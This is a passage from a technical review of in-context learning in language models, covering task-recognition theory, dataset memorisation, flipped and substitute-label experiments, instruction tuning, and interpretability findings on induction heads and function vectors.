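- No task makes any token impossible, so an odd-looking prompt never has zero probability.
- Every task has at least some minimum prior.

The tasks must also be different enough from one another, and the right answer must be clearly more probable than the alternatives.

Under these conditions, the probability of the prompt under a wrong task, relative to the right one, shrinks exponentially as demonstrations are added, as in the worked example. The number of demonstrations needed therefore depends on the logarithm of the prior. If the flipped task had prior odds of one to a billion instead of one to a million, it would need ten demonstrations instead of seven. Picking one task out of a million takes about 20 bits of information, and each demonstration supplies about three by shifting the odds ninefold.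 A model that had to build the rule from nothing would have no list of known tasks to pick from, so its demonstrations would have to specify the rule itself.

Wies and colleagues also proved that the result holds when labels are randomly flipped, which is consistent with the experiments of Min and colleagues. They conclude that in-context learning is "more about identifying the task than about learning it". Their framework makes this conclusion almost inevitable because it includes only tasks from pretraining. They leave other tasks as an open question.

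Two tasks that share the same inputs and differ only in a one-word label can never meet the theorem's requirement that tasks be different enough. The theorem assumes that no token is too improbable, which limits how much evidence a single token can supply. It therefore covers distinguishing sentiment classification from topic classification, but not from sentiment classification with flipped labels.

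### Why predicting text produces a recogniser

The theory so far assumes a model that has already learned to infer tasks. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, argue that ordinary pretraining must produce such a model. Pretraining minimises the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts each token, summed over all positions in a text. The loss at each position is lowest when the model's probabilities for the next token match the true probabilities given all earlier tokens. If the training texts come from several sources, the earlier tokens help identify the source, so the true probabilities depend on them. A model that ignored them would have a higher loss, so training that gets close to the minimum must produce a model that adapts to its context, whatever the network's design.

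In one experiment by Riechers and colleagues, half the training sequences mention "Mr. Wonka" and half "Mr. Dursley", with filler words between mentions. The first time "Mr." appears, a trained model can't predict which name follows. After one name has appeared, the model predicts the same name with high confidence. They got this result from both a transformer and a recurrent network, an older design that reads one token at a time.

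In another experiment, each training sequence records the tosses of one coin, drawn from a bag of coins with different biases. If the bag contains only one coin, earlier tosses don't help predict later ones and there is no in-context learning, just as Xie and colleagues found with a single concept. With very many coins, the model's avoidable uncertainty after ℓ tosses is about 1/(2ℓ), so it halves each time the number of tosses doubles. When the coin is fair, predictions get worse at first because the first few tosses make a biased coin look likely.

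This is plainly recognition when the bag holds three coins, but with a thousand coins whose biases are closely spaced, the same calculation amounts to estimating a coin's bias from its tosses, which a statistician would call learning. When there are enough similar tasks, recognising one is hard to tell from learning it, and for some tasks there may be no real difference.

Riechers and colleagues use "in-context learning" for any fall in loss as the context grows, which is close to the broad sense used by Lampinen and colleagues. Their argument applies only to contexts of the same kind as the training data, so it doesn't show that a model will perform well on a prompt unlike anything in pretraining. It may not cover a string of labeled film reviews, for example, because most web pages don't look like that.

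### Recalling the dataset itself

Some prompts do look like training text, because the datasets used to test in-context learning were in the pretraining data. Demonstrations could then help a model recognise the particular dataset as well as the task. Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, tested how much of such a dataset a model recalls when given demonstrations. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 and four datasets that earlier checks indicated were in its training data.

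Golchin and colleagues took 200 examples from each dataset and split each one 60% to 80% of the way through. They gave GPT-4 the first part and the label, and asked it to complete the example. The prompt also included between 0 and 200 demonstrations, which were other examples from the same dataset, split in the same way. An example counted as memorised if the completion matched the original exactly or nearly. GPT-4 judged the matches first, then people checked its verdicts and changed about 5% of them. The researchers used separate prompts to measure how accurately GPT-4 did the dataset's actual task on the same examples.

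Without demonstrations, GPT-4 completed 11% to 16.5% of the examples. It completed 18% to 63.5% with 25 or 50 demonstrations, and 24% to 75% with 100 or 200. The labels contributed little to this increase. An instruction that named the dataset helped when there were no demonstrations but made almost no difference once there were 25, as one would expect if the demonstrations had already identified the dataset. Some of the increase may have a simpler cause, however, because in the prompts without an instruction, only the demonstrations showed GPT-4 that it was supposed to complete a text.

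| Dataset and task | Memorised, with many demonstrations | Accuracy compared with zero-shot | Correlation between memorisation and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI (what a pronoun refers to) | up to 75% | higher | 1.00 |
| DBpedia (category of a Wikipedia entry) | about 53% | higher | 0.88 |
| TREC (type of question) | about 40% | higher | 0.91 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | up to 24% | lower | −0.30 |

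Demonstrations improved accuracy on the three datasets where memorisation reached about 40% or more, and on those datasets accuracy rose and fell closely with memorisation. Golchin and colleagues attribute the entire improvement on WNLI to memorisation, because differences in memorisation statistically explain all the variation in accuracy.

The correlations can't support this. Each is calculated from only five points, one for each number of demonstrations. Adding demonstrations could separately help a model learn the task and make it recall more text, which would produce the same near-perfect correlation even if the recalled text played no part in its answers. The 40% level is similarly uncertain, because it is based on four datasets and only RTE falls below it. GPT-J also performed close to chance on RTE when given correct labels, so demonstrations may fail there for reasons unrelated to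 memory.

GPT-4 was also more accurate on the examples it had memorised than on the others, with or without demonstrations. Those examples may be easier, or GPT-4 may remember their answers. The completion test can't distinguish these explanations, because it supplies the label and checks only the text. A better test would compare the gain from demonstrations on these datasets with the gain on examples of the same tasks written after the model's training ended. Golchin and colleagues chose only datasets that GPT-4 had already seen, so they don't have this comparison.

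## Learning a new rule from text examples

Many models follow demonstrations with substitute or flipped labels more often than chance. Such demonstrations would be of little use if they only helped a model recognise tasks from pretraining, because its prior is no help with substitute labels and gives the wrong answer with flipped ones. Researchers disagree about how completely models follow these demonstrations, which models can do it, and whether it amounts to learning.

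### Learning from labels improves with scale

Pan and colleagues tested models from three families (GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT), with 350 million to 175 billion weights. They gave the models 8, 16 or 32 demonstrations from 16 classification datasets, with correct labels, random labels or substitute labels (digits, letters or symbols). The prompts with correct or random labels also contained wording such as "The sentiment is", but those with substitute labels contained nothing that named the task.

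Accuracy with random labels hardly changed with model size or the number of demonstrations. With eight demonstrations, even the smallest GPT-3 model beat guessing by about 10 points, and the smallest OPT model by about 5. With substitute labels, small models did about as badly with 32 demonstrations as with 8, while large models kept improving. The largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 demonstrations to do as well with substitute labels as with correct ones. LLaMA-65B also improved, but still did worse with substitute labels than with correct ones. Pan and colleagues conclude that models of any size can recognise a task, but only large ones learn a new mapping from inputs to labels.

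Their best evidence for learning is that, with 32 demonstrations, the largest models did much better with substitute labels than with random ones. Prompts with random labels still contain the real answer words and wording that reveals the task, so a model that relied on recognizing the task should have done better with them.

The flat results with random labels are harder to interpret. Pan and colleagues treat them as a measure of recognition alone, but wrong labels will also mislead a model that uses the pairing of inputs and labels. Larger models may well be better at recognising tasks but lose that advantage by following the wrong labels, which would keep accuracy flat.

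### Flipped and substitute labels in larger models

Wei and colleagues tested five model families on seven datasets, with 16 demonstrations per class. They flipped a growing share of the labels and scored the answers against the true labels. When they flipped every label, the average accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it gave the flipped answer about three-quarters of the time. The accuracy of small models fell only slightly and often stayed above 50%. Wei and colleagues conclude that only large models can override their priors.

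Size can't be the whole explanation. The largest GPT-3 model has 175 billion weights, yet flipped labels lowered its accuracy only to chance, and Wei and colleagues count it as "small" because it behaved like the small models. The size of text-davinci-002 isn't public. Google's PaLM family allows a cleaner comparison because its models of 8, 62 and 540 billion weights had the same training data and procedure. With flipped labels, accuracy in that family fell as low as 31%. The dataset matters too. When the task was to tell subjective from objective sentences, models of every size tended to follow the flipped labels. Wei and colleagues have no explanation for this, but perhaps the models had only a weak prior about those two label words.

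With "foo" and "bar" as labels, large models again did better. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the two smaller PaLM models scored close to chance and the largest scored well above it. OpenAI's code-davinci-002 exceeded 80% on RTE and on a hate-speech dataset, while two smaller models from its family scored around chance on both. The largest GPT-3 model lost a lot of accuracy on many datasets, although Pan and colleagues found that it did well with arbitrary labels. The two studies used different datasets, label words and prompts, and it isn't clear which of these explains the different results.

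Almost every model did better with substitute labels than with flipped ones. The gap reached 74 points for text-curie-001, a mid-sized model, on film reviews. So a model that fails with flipped labels may still learn from the pairing when no strong prior conflicts with it.

In another experiment, Wei and colleagues replaced words in the demonstrations and the query with other words, using the same replacements throughout a prompt. When they replaced every word, even the largest models did no better than chance on almost all datasets. So a model that learns to label favourable reviews "bar" still has to understand the reviews.

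In the other experiment, each input was a list of 16 whole numbers between 1 and 1,000, and its label depended on whether a hidden weighted sum of those numbers was above a threshold. After 32 labeled lists, code-davinci-002 beat guessing by 19 points, while the smaller models in its family beat guessing by at most 9. Wei and colleagues used 100 test cases, so a score from guessing would typically differ from 50% by about 5 points. Luck could explain a 9-point lead, but probably not a 19-point one. This is better evidence of learning than the film reviews, since the model had no familiar concept to match to the label. It doesn't show that the model found the formula, though, because comparing the new list with the most similar labeled lists would probably beat guessing too.

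### Instruction tuning strengthens the prior

Instruction tuning is further training on many tasks phrased as instructions. Wei and colleagues compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM, the same models after instruction tuning. With substitute labels, tuning raised the average accuracy of the 8-billion-weight model by 9.6 points, almost to the level of the untuned 62-billion-weight model. The effect varied widely by task, from a gain of 28 points on film reviews to a loss of 23 on telling subjective sentences from objective ones.

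By contrast, no tuned model did better than guessing when labels were flipped, even when all of them were. Wei and colleagues infer that tuning improves learning from how inputs are paired with labels but strengthens the use of priors even more. This makes sense because the tuning tasks used ordinary answer words, which trained the models to rely on what those words mean.

*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) supports this explanation. Symbol tuning trains a model on tasks whose labels are arbitrary symbols, so the model has to work out their meaning from the prompt. Instruction tuning had weakened models' ability to follow flipped labels, and symbol tuning restored it, even though the training included no flipped labels. The symbol-tuned models did much better than guessing on some datasets, while the instruction-tuned models did not do so on any.

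Training a model to follow instructions doesn't always cause this harm, however. The text-davinci-002 model, which often followed flipped labels, belongs to OpenAI's InstructGPT family and had been trained this way.

### Scoring probabilities as well as answers

All of these results are measured by counting correct answers, which can hide a change in the model's predicted probabilities. Suppose the right answer is "positive" and a model gives it a probability of 95% with correct demonstrations and 55% with random ones. Accuracy is the same in both cases, because "positive" is still the more probable answer. But the log likelihood, the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, falls from −0.05 to −0.60.

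Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, therefore scored log likelihood as well as accuracy. They also measured entropy, which is 0 when a model is certain and highest when it spreads its probability evenly. They tested LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models on nine tasks, with every number of demonstrations from zero to as many as would fit in the prompt. This took little compute because a model reading a long prompt makes a prediction at every token. Its prediction just before the tenth demonstration's label, for example, is its answer after nine demonstrations.

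Random labels lowered the log likelihood of LLaMA-2-70B on all nine tasks. On film reviews it fell by 0.51, so the right answer typically received about 60% of the probability it had with correct labels. The smaller models also did worse in almost every case where they had beaten guessing with correct labels. Often the harm did not show up in accuracy. On film reviews, log likelihood and entropy got worse for all the Falcon models, but only the plain 40-billion-weight version lost much accuracy. The harm also grew with the number of demonstrations, so tests with a fixed 16 would have missed some of it.

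Kossen and colleagues conclude that predictions depend on how the demonstrations pair inputs with labels. The evidence for this is strong, but it doesn't yet show that the model has learned a new rule. A model that had only recognised the task as sentiment classification could become less confident when the labels are unreliable, while still classifying every review the same way.

Kossen and colleagues' authorship test comes closer to showing that models can learn a new rule. Two of the researchers took private messages they had written to each other and asked models to identify who wrote each one. The messages had never been public, so no model could have learned either person's style from them in pretraining. Every model except the instruction-tuned 7-billion-weight Falcon beat guessing, and LLaMA-2 models improved with size and with more demonstrations. The models were probably familiar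 with the idea of telling authors apart, but they could only learn the link between these messages and these two people from the prompt. They may have relied on something as simple as one author's favourite words or topics, but they would still have learned that from the demonstrations.

### How it differs from conventional learning

Kossen and colleagues compare in-context learning with an ideal learner that uses the labels, reaches the true rule if it gets enough data, and gives all the data equal weight. The authorship and random-label experiments show that models use the labels at least to some degree, but Kossen and colleagues argue that models lack the other two properties.

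When the labels were flipped and the flipped answers counted as correct, large models did clearly better than guessing. But they were less certain than with ordinary labels, and their certainty levelled off as demonstrations were added. At the longest prompts, the entropy gap between flipped and ordinary labels on film reviews was 0.52 for LLaMA-2-7B and 0.17 for LLaMA-2-70B, where an even split between two answers has an entropy of 0.69. On news topics, which had four possible answers, the gap was larger for the 70B model than for the 7B model, so a larger model doesn't always have a smaller gap. Telling the models that the labels were flipped helped at first but made no difference once there were many demonstrations. Models learned arbitrary labels such as "A" and "B" more slowly than ordinary labels but faster than flipped ones, and it didn't matter which letter stood for which class.

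Kossen and colleagues describe the influence of pretraining as permanent. The levelling off makes this plausible, but they could observe it only up to the maximum prompt length of 2023 models. Slow further improvement over thousands of demonstrations would have been hard to detect.

Kossen and colleagues tested for equal weighting by changing the rule partway through the prompt. Some prompts switched from ordinary labels to flipped ones, some did the reverse, and others alternated. Once all three kinds of prompt had shown the same number of ordinary and flipped labels, an ideal learner should give the same answer for each. The models instead favoured whichever rule they had seen more recently. This result also counts against the simple Bayesian account in the example with the odds of a flipped task, where order makes no difference.

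Whether this process still counts as learning depends on the standard. Kossen and colleagues acknowledge that existing learning algorithms don't always have these three properties either. Giving more weight to recent examples can be sensible, since ordinary text changes subject and a rule from the last few lines is more likely to still apply than an earlier one.

Kossen and colleagues also dispute Wei and colleagues' claims that large models can override their priors and that small ones ignore flipped labels. They disagree partly about what "override" means. Wei and colleagues count a prior as overridden when the model gives the flipped answer more often than not, while Kossen and colleagues also require the model to become as certain as it is with ordinary labels. A large model can easily meet the first standard without meeting the second. The disagreement about small models is more substantial,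 because Kossen and colleagues found changes in probability that Wei and colleagues couldn't have seen from accuracy alone.

### Two studies from 2025 with opposite conclusions

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, found that models with 1 to 12 billion weights can't flip their labels at all. A month earlier, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, concluded that even models with about 1 billion weights learn flipped tasks. Their models included transformers, state-space models and hybrids of the two. A transformer can look back at each earlier token, while a state-space model carries forward a running summary of the earlier text.

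The studies differ in almost everything that could affect the result:

| | Krishna Kumar | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | eight transformers, mostly instruction-tuned | seven models without instruction tuning |
| Tasks | eight, including sentiment, news topics and hate speech | 16, including sentiment, stance and hate speech |
| Label words | real ones, swapped or rotated | real ones, each replaced by a wrong option |
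| Demonstrations | 1 to 8 | 4 to 32 |
| Measure | answer must match both the true and the flipped label | macro-F1 against the flipped labels |
| Reported result | exactly zero | gains of about 5 to 9 points with 32 demonstrations |

The conflict comes mostly from the measures. Krishna Kumar reports a "semantic override rate" of zero for every model and task, and describes the rate as correctness under the flipped meaning of the labels. But the formula counts an answer only if it equals both the true label and the flipped label. These are always different, so even a model that followed every flipped label would score zero.

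The accuracies in the same study are more informative. If a model judges reviews correctly with probability a, and then reverses its answer with probability f, its accuracy on the true labels will be

b = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)f, which gives f = (a − b) / (2a − 1)

Here a is accuracy with correct demonstrations and b is accuracy with flipped ones. An f of 0% means the flip had no effect, and 100% means a complete reversal. The formula assumes that the model is equally likely to reverse right and wrong judgements, so the results are approximate. The table applies it to Krishna Kumar's scores on film reviews with eight demonstrations.

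| Model | Accuracy, correct labels | Accuracy, flipped labels | Implied reversal, f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 91.9% | 37.4% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 92.5% | 47.4% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 52.1% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-12B, instruction-tuned | 93.1% | 63.0% | 35% |
| Gemma-3-4B, instruction-tuned | 90.7% | 81.6% | 11% |

The same calculation gives about 84% for text-davinci-002 in Wei and colleagues' test, which used four times as many demonstrations and averaged over several datasets. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B had a strong prior, scoring 90.5% on film reviews without demonstrations, but it still gave the flipped answer 63% of the time. Its accuracy on the true labels dropped from 66% with four flipped demonstrations to 37% with eight, with no sign of levelling off. Krishna Kumar's conclusion that few-shot prompts can't override the meaning of label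 words is therefore too strong, at least for this model. But most of the small models followed the flipped rule no more than half the time, and Gemma-3-4B's answers hardly changed.

Instruction tuning seems to have had the effect Wei and colleagues describe. Given eight demonstrations with flipped labels, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B stayed closer to the true labels than the base model did on four of the five two-class datasets.

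Wang and colleagues' experiment has a different problem. They sensibly scored answers against the flipped labels, and every model improved with more demonstrations, but the models had little prior to override. Without demonstrations, Llama-3.2-1B already scored higher on the flipped labels (38.5) than on the true ones (27.7). The other models did about equally well on both or better on the flipped labels. With 32 demonstrations, all seven scored only between 41 and 47 on the flipped task, and six of them scored higher on it than on the ordinary task with correct demonstrations.

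The results show that all three designs can adjust to an unusual mapping, but not that a model of this size can give up a strong prior. Krishna Kumar's hate-speech results need the same caution, because Gemma-3-1B gave the flipped answer 64% of the time with eight demonstrations but 70% of the time with none.

Together, the two studies suggest that small models can partly follow flipped labels, depending on the model, the strength of its prior and the number of demonstrations. This explanation fits the evidence better than a simple threshold in model size.

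### Artificial tasks with up to 100 demonstrations

de Wynter tried to make the prior useless in a different way, by using tasks on artificial strings. One task was to decide whether a string of zeros and ones has an even number of zeros. Others asked whether one string is another written backwards, whether a sequence of moves solves a maze, or what balance is left in a vending machine after a series of operations. There were nine tasks and up to 100 demonstrations, and each of four models made 1.89 million predictions. De Wynter deliberately mislabeled 5% of the cases, so a model that had truly learned a task could score at most about 95%.

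The results varied widely, even between similar tasks. The models averaged 94% at finding a fixed pattern in a string and 80% on counting zeros, but 61% on reversed strings and 63% on solving mazes, where guessing gives 50%. They reached only 16% on computing the vending machine's balance, and more demonstrations hardly helped. The models usually needed 50 to 100 demonstrations to reach their best averages, many more than the handful people tend to use.

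Some of this improvement comes from producing answers in the right format. When the prompt contained no instruction, accuracy at completing a path through a maze rose from 9% with two demonstrations to 77% with 100. De Wynter counted unreadable replies as wrong, and guessing between the two answers would give 50%, so a score of 9% must mean that most replies were unreadable. The rise from 50% to 77% is therefore better evidence of learning than the rise from 9% to 50%.

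De Wynter also replaced the instruction with random words. Accuracy was very low at first, but as demonstrations were added it approached the level reached with a proper instruction, so demonstrations could eventually make up for the missing instruction. This doesn't establish whether the rule was new to the model, because although the strings were new, parity and reversed strings are textbook exercises that will have appeared in any large model's pretraining data.

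Under de Wynter's definition, a learner must also succeed on cases that differ from the examples it saw. Accuracy fell as the test strings became less like the demonstrations, and fell most steeply when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning but not a robust one, because it relies on statistical regularities in the prompt. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) take a similar position in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, a study that also examined models' internal activity. They argue that in-context learning goes beyond memorising the training data but isn't an independent symbolic algorithm.

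However, this standard is demanding. De Wynter compared the models with conventional methods such as decision trees and nearest-neighbour classification, which also got worse on unfamiliar cases in every task except counting zeros. Few people would say that a decision tree doesn't learn. The conventional methods beat the language models' average on about half of the tasks where the two were compared, but the conventional methods had 2,000 training examples and the language models had at most 100.

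### Could a model simply reverse its usual answer?

A model might follow flipped labels by judging each review as usual and then giving the opposite word. Both steps are familiar from pretraining, so the demonstrations would have taught it only to reverse its answer.

Giving the opposite label is a less useful shortcut in tasks with more classes. Two labels can be assigned to two classes in only two ways, but four labels can be assigned to four classes in 24. Krishna Kumar rotated the labels of news articles, so that world news became "sports", sports became "business", business became "technology" and technology became "world", which left no opposite label to give. With eight demonstrations, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B gave the rotated label for 21% of articles, the true label for 44% and another wrong label for 35%. Guessing would have produced the rotated label 25% of the time,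 so the model no longer relied consistently on its prior but had not found the new rule. This part of the study does support Krishna Kumar's conclusion, although the test was hard because each topic appeared only about twice in the prompt.

Substitute labels also rule out simple negation, since "foo" isn't the opposite of anything. On film reviews, though, the model only has to learn which new word goes with which class. The authorship test and the lists of 16 numbers require more, because the model also has to learn from the prompt what separates the classes.

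*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) includes a task in which neither the inputs nor the labels mean anything. Each input is three invented words, such as "kludom trolom blidom". The label is "quil" if the words end in "-om" and "zorp" if they end in "-ak". After 12 demonstrations, the model has to label a new input. It can't use the meaning of the words or reverse a familiar answer. But it could still succeed by finding the demonstrations with the most similar endings and repeating their label, so success doesn't show that it learned the rule.

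To test directly whether a model is simply reversing its answers, the demonstrations could flip the labels of only some inputs. For example, they could swap "positive" and "negative" for reviews of comedies but not dramas. A model that reversed every answer would then get only the comedies right, and a model that kept to its prior would get only the dramas right, so both would score 50% on a test set with equal numbers of each. To do better, a model would have to learn when the swap applies. It would be difficult to succeed by copying if the demonstrations covered different films from the test reviews and used different wording.

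Such a test would be particularly useful for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. A reasoning model could score highly with flipped labels by writing down that the labels are swapped and then applying the swap to each query, which wouldn't show that it can learn an unfamiliar rule. The flipped-label experiments described here used models that produced a label almost immediately. De Wynter also excluded reasoning models, but expects them to do better on the artificial tasks and remain inconsistent on complex ones.

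A model may also pick up a structure from the prompt without being able to use it, a problem examined in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026). In one experiment, extending the context to a length of 1,500 didn't improve the models' next-token predictions, even though the earlier contexts were shorter for nearly every combination of model and structure. More examples therefore don't always help when a model fails to apply what the prompt contains.

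## What happens inside text models

A model's answers often fit more than one explanation, so researchers also examine and alter the computation that produces them. In text models, they have found two mechanisms that could implement some of the processes described so far. Induction heads copy tokens from earlier in the prompt, and function vectors represent the task shown in the demonstrations.

Both depend on attention heads. A transformer keeps a vector, the hidden state, for every token in the prompt and updates it layer by layer. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between tokens. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted sum of the information there, and adds the result to the hidden state. To find out what a head contributes, researchers can ablate it by replacing its output with zeros or its average value,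 then measure how the model's predictions change.

### How an induction head copies

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a circuit of two heads in different layers. They illustrate its effects with the opening of *Harry Potter*, where "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley", which the model reads as several tokens beginning with "D". When "Mrs" appears again, the circuit works like this:

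1. A head in an earlier layer has already copied information about each token into the position after it. The hidden state at "D" therefore records that the token before it was "Mrs".
2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head gives most of its weight to positions that come after an earlier "Mrs", which here means "D".
3. The head copies "D" into the hidden state, which makes "D" more probable as the next token.

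If the next token is "D", the same steps make the rest of the name more probable. But at one point in the text, "Mrs Potter" follows two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", and models predict "Potter" there less well after induction heads form than before.

Olsson and colleagues tracked 34 transformers through training and measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, this difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 in models with more than one layer, then stayed level. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models, which can't contain the two-step circuit, showed neither change. When the researchers changed the design so that a single head could match on the previous token, one-layer models developed in-context learning too.

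Ablation gave the strongest evidence. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the measured in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues did not ablate their largest models, and they describe the evidence there as correlational.

Literal copying explains only some few-shot answers. In the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", the current token is an arrow, so an induction head would make "Red" and "Green" more probable because they followed the earlier arrows, although the answer is "Yellow". Literal copying could explain why models repeat earlier answers and keep to the label space. Olsson and colleagues suggest a fuzzier version that matches similar tokens as well as identical ones. Given film reviews, such a head could find the demonstration most like the query and copy its label.

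### Extracting a task as a vector

The "Yellow" example comes from *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023), which tested whether a model compresses its demonstrations into one vector. Hendel et al. gave the model the demonstrations followed by an unrelated query, "Plum →", and recorded the hidden state of the last arrow at an intermediate layer. The query had to be unrelated because a vector recorded after "Corn →" might already contain the answer. They then gave the model "Corn →" without the demonstrations and replaced the arrow's hidden state at that layer with the recorded one.

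Hendel and colleagues tested 18 simple tasks on seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion weights. Inserting the vector in place of demonstrations kept about 80–90% of the accuracy achieved with demonstrations. With neither, accuracy was only 10–20%. They also inserted a vector that conflicted with the demonstrations in the prompt. When the demonstrations showed the next letter of the alphabet and the vector came from a letter-capitalising task, the model capitalised the letter 77% of the time.

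Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built a similar vector from individual attention heads. They first recorded each head's average output at the last token of correct prompts for a task. Then they shuffled the answers among the demonstrations and substituted the recorded average, one head at a time. A head's score is the resulting gain in the probability of the right answer y:

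score(a) = P(y | shuffled prompt, a replaced by its average) − P(y | shuffled prompt)

The function vector for a task is the sum of the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads. In GPT-J, ten heads were enough. Todd and colleagues added the vector to the hidden state of the last token, about a third of the way through the layers, and measured accuracy on six tasks that included antonyms, capital cities and French translation.

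| Model | No demonstrations | With vector | Shuffled demonstrations | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures cover only queries the model had answered correctly with ten proper demonstrations, so they show how much of an existing ability the vector restores. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J completed the sentence "When I think of the word [query word], it usually means", it gave the antonym 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% with it.

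As in the random-label experiments, shuffled demonstrations alone help considerably. The heads that Todd and colleagues selected restore some of what shuffling destroys, so at least part of the information they carry depends on how inputs and outputs are paired. But the model may use the pairing only to select a task it learned in training. Todd and colleagues describe a function vector as triggering a procedure, and their six tasks are all familiar from ordinary text. When Hendel and colleagues decoded task vectors into their highest-scoring words, a French-to-English vector produced "English", although the word was not in the prompt. The vector looks more like a reference to an already learned task than a rule built from the examples.

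### Which heads few-shot accuracy depends on

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They scored every head for induction, using repeated sequences of random tokens, and for its contribution to function vectors. The top 2% of heads on each measure hardly overlapped, and in seven models they didn't overlap at all. Even so, heads that scored highly on one measure tended to score fairly highly on the other.

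This correlation had confounded earlier ablation studies. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the top induction heads without further controls, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads. When they spared the induction heads that were also top function-vector heads, accuracy in models with more than 1 billion weights fell about as much as it did with random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially. The two kinds of head mattered about equally in the smallest model, and the gap between them widened with model size.

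The disagreement with Olsson and colleagues is mostly about what to measure. In all but the smallest models, removing induction heads did more damage to the difference in loss between early and late tokens, while removing function-vector heads did more damage to few-shot accuracy. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same split in three more models. However, the two built with the growing and looping techniques in the title relied more on induction heads than the standard model did.

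The choice of tasks also favours function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt took most of their tasks from Todd and colleagues. In a typical task, such as naming a capital city, nearly every input has a different answer, so a head that copies an earlier answer helps little. Induction heads could matter more when the demonstrations closely resemble the query and share its label.

Induction may still help models develop function vectors. In training snapshots of the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started as induction heads, and Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change in the other direction. They suggest that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps the more complex one develop, but they haven't tested whether function vectors would form without induction.

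### How demonstrations combine, and what one vector misses

In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how a function vector forms from several demonstrations, mainly in a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion weights. They blocked attention so that information from only one demonstration at a time could reach the end of the prompt, and extracted a vector for each. A weighted sum of these vectors closely matched the vector from the full prompt and recovered most of its effect.

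However, the weights depend on how ambiguous each demonstration is. In some prompts, two-thirds of the demonstrations fitted more than one task. For example, a word already in capitals could be an example of either capitalising or copying. The function-vector heads gave more weight to the demonstrations that fitted only one task, especially when demonstrations could exchange information through attention. Adding up contributions in this way resembles the Bayesian account, but this doesn't establish that the model computes probabilities of tasks.

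A single vector works poorly when the answer depends on the input in a more complicated way. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, compared several ways of replacing eight demonstrations. Their own method starts from an exact identity for the output u of an attention head:

u = w·u′ + b

Here u′ is the output the head would have if it couldn't attend to the demonstrations, w is the share of its attention that remains on the rest of the prompt, and b is what it reads from the demonstrations. Xiong and colleagues averaged w and b over several prompts and applied them to the heads' outputs on a new query without demonstrations. They did this throughout the query and the answer, so the effect varies with the input. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-8B in percent.

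| Task | No demonstrations | Task vector | Function vector | Averaged w and b | Eight demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convert to capitals | 0.0 | 94.5 | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Translate | 0.0 | 49.2 | 36.7 | 67.2 | 68.8 |
| Reverse | 0.0 | 9.4 | 21.1 | 60.2 | 67.2 |
| Remove duplicates | 0.0 | 9.4 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 76.6 |

*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as successfully formed only if it performs close to ordinary in-context learning and better than a prompt with no demonstrations. By that standard, the vector for capitals succeeds and the one for reversal fails. The model can evidently reverse a sequence without the demonstrations in the prompt, so it isn't copying from them, but one vector at one position doesn't contain everything the model uses. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, reversal accuracy fell from 39% to 8% when Xiong and colleagues applied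 their averages only to the fixed wording around the query, not to the query's content or the answer.

Some heads that respond to the demonstrated task suppress the correct answer. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave three Pythia models four pairs of digits labelled A or B according to a hidden rule. One group of heads supported the correct label for a new pair, and another suppressed it. Removing the second group raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. Where the gain was largest, from 54.6% to 61.4%, removing both groups left the average preference for the correct label almost unchanged, so a researcher who only tested them together could have concluded that neither mattered.

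Those accuracies are low for a choice between two labels, but even a perfect learner would get some of these prompts wrong, because the demonstrations don't always determine the rule. In Wang's example, the pairs 3,5 and 4,5 have the label A, while 1,2 and 2,3 have the label B. The intended rule is that A means a sum above 7, which makes the query 6,3 an A. But the demonstrations fit another of the possible rules equally well, that A means a second digit above 3, which makes the query a B.

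### Linear regression in context

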